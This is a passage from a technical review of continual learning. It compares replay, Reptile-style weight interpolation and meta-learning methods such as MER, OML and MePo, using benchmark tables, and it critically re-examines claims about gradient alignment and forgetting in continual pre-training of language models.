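Inamdar and colleagues measure that more directly. After each task, they take the saved network, train it on a single past or future task with up to ten examples and ten gradient steps, and test it on that task. They do this for every past and future task. Old tasks improved far more than tasks the network had never seen, so the network was recovering knowledge it still had, not just learning quickly. MER scaled poorly beyond digits. On CIFAR-100 in 20 tasks, it was the slowest method to adapt to new tasks, although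 it aims to align gradients. Inamdar and colleagues attribute this to its single-example batches.

They also propose a measure of speed alone, called per-shot plasticity. It rescales the loss so that the worst value is 1 and the best is 0, then averages the area under the curve as the number of examples grows. A network whose loss goes from 2.0 to 1.2 to 1.0 with zero, one and two examples scores 0.35. One that goes from 2.0 to 1.8 to 1.0 scores 0.65, which is worse. The rescaling hides how good the network was initially, so the measure can favor one that starts badly and improves quickly. Plain training scored best overall, and replay methods looked slow to adapt even though their accuracy was high.

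To improve adaptation, Inamdar and colleagues apply MAML to a few examples from the next one to three tasks before training on those tasks. This made most methods adapt slightly faster, sometimes on old tasks too. But it requires examples from future tasks, which a real stream may not provide.

Forgetting looks less serious when networks are tested after re-adapting to an old task, but this kind of test suits only some uses. Each test starts from the same saved network, so adapting to one old task cannot damage another. Re-adapting also requires someone to know which task is coming and to have examples of it. A network that must recognise classes from all its tasks at once cannot rely on re-adapting.

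## Large pretrained models: what survives at scale

MER's Reptile update needs no second derivatives, which makes it one of the easiest of these methods to use on a large language model. Some language models, including those in *Retrievable Gradients*, are trained with exact meta-gradients, but mainly to take in new text, not to protect old knowledge. In *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models*, Abbes, Subbaraj and colleagues tried a simplified MER on Llama-type models with about 99 million, 560 million, 1 billion and 6 billion parameters. The models were trained on English, then French, then German, with 100 billion tokens of each. One 1-billion-parameter model went on to Arabic and Japanese.

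### Replay from disk, with a step back every 500 batches

The training is mostly ordinary. AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks the weights slightly at each step, goes through the new text once in batches of 4,096 examples. Abbes and colleagues add two things:

1. Old text fills 0, 25 or 50% of each batch. It comes from a buffer on disk, which has room for everything the model has seen.
2. After every 500 batches, the program moves the weights to a point a tenth of the way from where they were 500 batches earlier to where they are now.

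With 25% replay, three quarters of each batch is new, so training on the same new text takes 1/0.75 = 1.33 times as much computation. With 50% replay, it takes twice as much. The interpolation adds about three operations per weight every 500 batches, which is negligible, and requires storing one copy of the old weights.

Replay seems to be worth the extra computation. With 50% replay, the 560-million-parameter model took about as much computation as the 1-billion-parameter model without replay, but finished with a lower loss averaged over the three languages (2.29 against 2.50). From trends fitted across all four model sizes, Abbes and colleagues conclude that a developer should add 25% replay first, then use any further computation for a larger model instead of more replay.

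### Benchmark scores

Abbes and colleagues tested the models on HellaSwag (choosing the most likely continuation of a passage), PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) and PubMedQA (biomedical questions). All three are in English, so the scores depend heavily on how well a model retained English, the first language it was trained on.

In the main text, the 560-million-parameter model averages 67.5 with 25% replay and interpolation, 66.4 with replay only, 65.4 with interpolation only and 67.33 with joint training on all three languages. Averages calculated from the individual scores in the appendix are 6.7 points lower in all four cases, but the gaps are almost the same. The discrepancy matters more at 6 billion parameters. The main text reports 77.1 for 50% replay with interpolation and 72.6 for joint training, but the joint model's individual scores average 76.0, which reduces the lead from 4.5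 points to 1.1. The averages below come from the individual scores.

| Training | 99 million | 560 million | 1 billion | 6 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 41.9 | 58.0 | 60.7 | 69.3 |
| Interpolation only | 47.5 | 58.8 | 60.2 | 71.1 |
| 25% replay | 50.6 | 59.7 | 61.5 | 75.6 |
| 25% replay and interpolation | 54.4 | 60.8 | 61.5 | 76.8 |
| 50% replay | 55.4 | 60.7 | 64.0 | 72.9 |
| 50% replay and interpolation | 58.2 | 61.2 | 63.8 | 77.1 |
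| Joint training | 51.9 | 60.7 | 62.4 | 76.0 |

Adding interpolation to replay gained about three to four points in the smallest model, around one point or less at 560 million parameters, and nothing at 1 billion. The 4.2-point gain at 6 billion parameters with 50% replay comes mostly from PubMedQA, where 50% replay alone scored 64.9, below both 25% replay (73.2) and no protection (66.5). That low score looks more like a bad run than an effect of replay. The gain on the other two benchmarks averaged 1.2 points. Abbes and colleagues report no error bars or repeated runs with different seeds, and they used a single order of languages, so differences of a point or so could easily be noise.

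Abbes and colleagues suggest that replay may beat joint training because learning the languages in order acts as a curriculum, but extra computation is a simpler explanation. To get through 300 billion new tokens, a model with 25% replay processes 400 billion in total, and one with 50% replay processes 600 billion. Joint training presumably processed 300 billion.

Replay alone may leave little room for improvement. In *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024), Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues combined replay with a learning rate that rises and decays again for each new dataset. This matched full retraining for a 405-million-parameter model moving from English to German and a 10-billion-parameter model moving between two English datasets.

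### Better learning or less forgetting?

The validation losses help to show what interpolation does. Here are the English losses of the 560-million-parameter model (lower is better):

| Training | Just after English | After French and German | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 3.30 | 4.20 | 0.90 |
| Interpolation only | 3.10 | 4.00 | 0.90 |
| 25% replay | 2.90 | 3.53 | 0.63 |
| 25% replay and interpolation | 2.70 | 3.38 | 0.68 |
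| 50% replay | 2.55 | 3.12 | 0.57 |
| 50% replay and interpolation | 2.35 | 2.90 | 0.55 |

Interpolation lowered the English loss by 0.20 when the model had not yet seen any other language and had no earlier task to forget. When the model then trained on other languages, its English loss rose about as much with interpolation as without it. Across all four model sizes, interpolation lowered the loss just after English in 11 of 12 comparisons but reduced the later rise in only four. Its benefit therefore seems to come mainly from better learning rather than less forgetting, although two of the three comparisons at 1 billion parameters are the clearest exceptions.

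Replay reduced the rise by about a third in this model. But it also lowered the English loss by 0.40 to 0.75 during the first stage, when the buffer could only repeat English text. That is a large effect for repetition, so the runs may have differed in some other way too.

Abbes and colleagues interpret their results differently. By their forgetting score, which compares the final loss with the best earlier one, models trained with 50% replay and interpolation forgot least at every size. The losses do not clearly support this. For example, the smallest model's English loss rose by 0.75 with 50% replay and interpolation, and by 0.60 with 50% replay alone. In the five-language run, they report that models without replay forgot much more than before, with or without interpolation, while those with 50% replay and interpolation forgot little.

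### The same update as an ordinary optimiser

Zhang and colleagues' Lookahead optimiser uses the same interpolation, and it can help even without a sequence of tasks. On ImageNet, it reached 75.1% accuracy after 50 epochs, compared with 74.4% for ordinary training.

As with MER, the benefit may come from averaging out noise in the weights. Let s be the fraction of a displacement that survives the inner steps, and ε the fraction of the movement that Lookahead keeps. Zhang and colleagues' result for a noisy quadratic loss simplifies to say that the variance, relative to plain gradient descent, settles at

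ε(1 + s) / [ε(1 + s) + 2(1 − ε)]

With ε = 0.1, about 5% of the noise remains in sharp directions, where s is near 0, and 10% in flat ones, where s is near 1. Interpolation could therefore remove at least 90% of the noise without aligning any gradients. However, this estimate assumes plain gradient descent. Abbes and colleagues used AdamW with a decaying learning rate, which would already have removed some of the noise by the end of training on each language.

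Related optimisers also speed up language-model training when the data never change. DiLoCo trains a model on several groups of processors that rarely communicate. Each group takes many steps by itself, and an outer step then applies the average of their parameter changes. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) points out that DiLoCo with a single group is a variant of Lookahead. According to *Smoothing DiLoCo with Primal Averaging for Faster Training of LLMs* (2025), this single-group version reached AdamW's final loss up to 6.3% sooner on a 160-million-parameter Llama model.

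Kallusky, Nandavanam and colleagues (2025), in *SNOO*, report larger gains. On Llama models of 125 million to 1 billion parameters, AdamW alone needed 1.4 to 1.69 times as much computation to reach the same loss. Their models also overfitted less to repeated text, which could matter for replay. But *SNOO* attributes most of the gain to Nesterov momentum, which carries part of each outer movement into the next. Abbes and colleagues use no outer momentum, so these results are only indirect evidence about their method.

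### Why alignment is a doubtful explanation

Abbes and colleagues credit gradient alignment for the gains from interpolation, but do not report dot products or cosine similarities. The theory also fits their settings poorly, because Nichol and colleagues' expansion assumes plain gradient steps that add up to a small change. AdamW can move a weight by roughly the learning rate at every step. At a learning rate of 0.0003, which Kallusky and colleagues found near-optimal for their Llama models, 500 steps in the same direction would move a weight by about 0.15, probably several times its original size.

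The batches also limit the benefit of sequential steps, which favor weights at which different batches have similar gradients. Here every batch contains the same mixture of old and new text, and with 4,096 examples in each, the gradients of two batches should already be nearly the same. Without replay, the batches contain no old text whose gradients could be aligned with those of the new text.

There is also some doubt about how much of the movement the program kept. If each example has 2,048 tokens, a language takes about 12,000 steps without replay, with only 24 interpolations. Keeping a tenth of the movement each time should slow learning severely, yet the models with interpolation usually learned each language better. In *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026), the best outer steps without momentum were 1.2 to 1.6 times the inner movement, although averaging over several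 groups may favor larger steps.

The code description in Chandar Lab's *Continual Pre-Training with Replay + Gradient Alignment (GPT-NeoX)* gives a formula that multiplies the current weights by 1 − ε, which could mean that the program kept nine tenths of the movement. That would resolve the puzzle of the slow learning, but it would also weaken the noise explanation, because with ε = 0.9 the variance falls by only 10 to 18%.

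A useful control would add the same interpolation to joint training. If the loss fell by as much as it did in the sequential runs, the benefit would have little to do with forgetting.

### Aligning languages one batch at a time

*Sequential Reptile* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2021) provides better evidence for gradient alignment in a pretrained model. The researchers fine-tuned multilingual BERT, an early pretrained language model, on several languages at once. During ordinary fine-tuning, the gradients of different languages became less similar, and the model lost some of what it had learned in pretraining.

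The experiment compared two versions of Reptile. Standard Reptile runs a separate inner loop for each language and averages the results, so it aligns gradients only between batches in the same language. Sequential Reptile runs one inner loop in which each batch comes from a randomly chosen language, so it also aligns gradients between languages. Both versions then move the initial weights part of the way toward the result. The table shows F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, averaged over nine languages for question answering and twelve for named-entity recognition.

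| Training | Question answering | Finding names |
|---|---|---|
| One model per language | 75.1 | 83.3 |
| Ordinary joint fine-tuning | 76.5 | 82.9 |
| Standard Reptile | 77.5 | 83.7 |
| Sequential Reptile | 78.5 | 87.5 |

Mixing languages within the inner loop improved on standard Reptile by 1.0 and 3.8 points. Smoothing alone is unlikely to explain this, since both versions interpolate, though averaging separate inner loops may also move the weights differently. Lee and colleagues had all the languages available throughout, so they did not test learning them in sequence. Their design suggests that continual pre-training could put old and new text in separate batches so that the inner steps can align them.

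### Sparse replay for language tasks

An earlier study of BERT shows how easily the effect of replay timing can be mistaken for a benefit of meta-learning. In *Meta-Learning with Sparse Experience Replay for Lifelong Language Learning*, Holla, Mishra and colleagues trained BERT on five text-classification datasets in a single pass, without telling it which task each example came from. Their version of OML takes inner steps on the final layer using five batches of new text, then updates the whole model with a first-order meta-gradient on a sixth. About once in every hundred rounds, the sixth batch comes from the replay buffer. Overall, the model replays one example for every hundred new ones.

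Averaged over four dataset orders with three runs each, accuracy was 20.8% for plain training and 24.6% for OML without replay. Replay without meta-learning reached 67.3%, OML with the same amount of replay reached 75.7%, and joint training reached 79.4%.

Most of OML's 8.4-point gain over plain replay disappears when plain replay draws from the buffer more often. OML makes only one lasting update to BERT for every six batches, so it makes about 100 between replays, while plain replay makes 600. Holla and colleagues therefore ran plain replay with smaller draws every 100 updates, keeping the total amount of replay the same. Accuracy rose to 74.4%, which leaves a gain of about 1.3 points from meta-learning. They also tested ANML with replay and found that removing its gating network made no significant difference.

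On a second benchmark, identifying relations between things named in a sentence, OML with replay scored 69.5%, plain replay 65.4% and joint training 85.7%. Raising the replay rate from 1% to 4% brought OML to 75.5% and plain replay to 69.2%. The outer loop may therefore help more on this task, but the paper reports no control for timing there.

### MePo: practising on the pretraining data

Meta Post-Refinement (MePo), from Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *MePo*, moves the outer loop back before deployment, as OML and ANML do, but takes its practice tasks from the data used to pretrain the model, here a vision transformer (an image classifier with the same basic architecture as a language model). Each round has four steps:

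1. The program samples some classes from the pretraining data, divides them at random into a sequence of tasks, and sets aside some images of each class.
2. It trains a copy of the whole network on the tasks in order.
3. It trains the copy on the images it set aside, from all the tasks together.
4. It moves the original weights part of the way toward the copy, as in Reptile.

Each round divides the classes at random, so any two classes are equally likely to come in either order. Reptile's alignment term depends on this condition, which a single fixed stream violates.

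MePo's second part does not involve meta-learning. It stores the covariance matrix of the refined network's features, which records how they vary together on pretraining images. During the real stream, it transforms the features of each new batch to match that matrix and blends the result with the original features.

Sun and colleagues tested MePo without stored examples on single-pass streams in which classes can reappear in later tasks. They added it to existing methods that learn a small set of prompts (extra inputs to the network) instead of retraining the network. With one of these methods, MISA, and a network pretrained mostly without labels, adding MePo raised accuracy averaged over the stream from 62.9% to 78.0% on CIFAR-100 and from 42.8% to 55.3% on a dataset of bird species. The refinement uses about 0.15% as much data as the original pretraining, and the stored matrix adds 0.67%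 to the network's size.

The next table separates the two parts on ImageNet-R, a set of drawings, paintings and other unusual renderings of objects. It gives MISA's percentage accuracy, averaged over the stream.

| How the network was pretrained | MISA alone | With refinement | With covariance matching | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With labels | 51.5 | 52.4 | 53.6 | 54.9 |
| Without labels, then on a smaller labelled set | 50.9 | 56.7 | 57.7 | 64.2 |
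| Without labels | 40.9 | 50.2 | 44.2 | 57.0 |

The refinement alone helped most where the network had never trained on labels, and added less than a point where pretraining had used them throughout. Because MePo's practice tasks use labelled images, some of the gain may come from giving the network labels for the first time, not from preparing it to learn in sequence. With another prompt method, DualPrompt, MePo instead lowered final accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 67.2% to 58.0% in the network that had learned mostly without labels.

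The follow-up, *MePo++* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), partly answers the question about labels by grouping unlabelled images into clusters and treating these as the practice classes. It also compares the new refinement with other ways of preparing the same network, which had been pretrained with labels. On CIFAR-100 with DualPrompt, the refinement raised final accuracy by 7.2 points, compared with 1.8 for ordinary joint training on pretraining data, 2.0 for training on a sequence of tasks and 0.1 for OML. More training on similar data does not account for a gain that large, so the outer loop does seem to help here. On the bird species, though, the gain was only 1.5 points.

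With both parts, MePo++ beat the strongest existing method in all 18 combinations of three networks, three datasets and two accuracy measures, by an average of 7.9 points. The second part also changed and now trains features of the same class to stay close together, so the average gain does not measure the effect of meta-learning alone.
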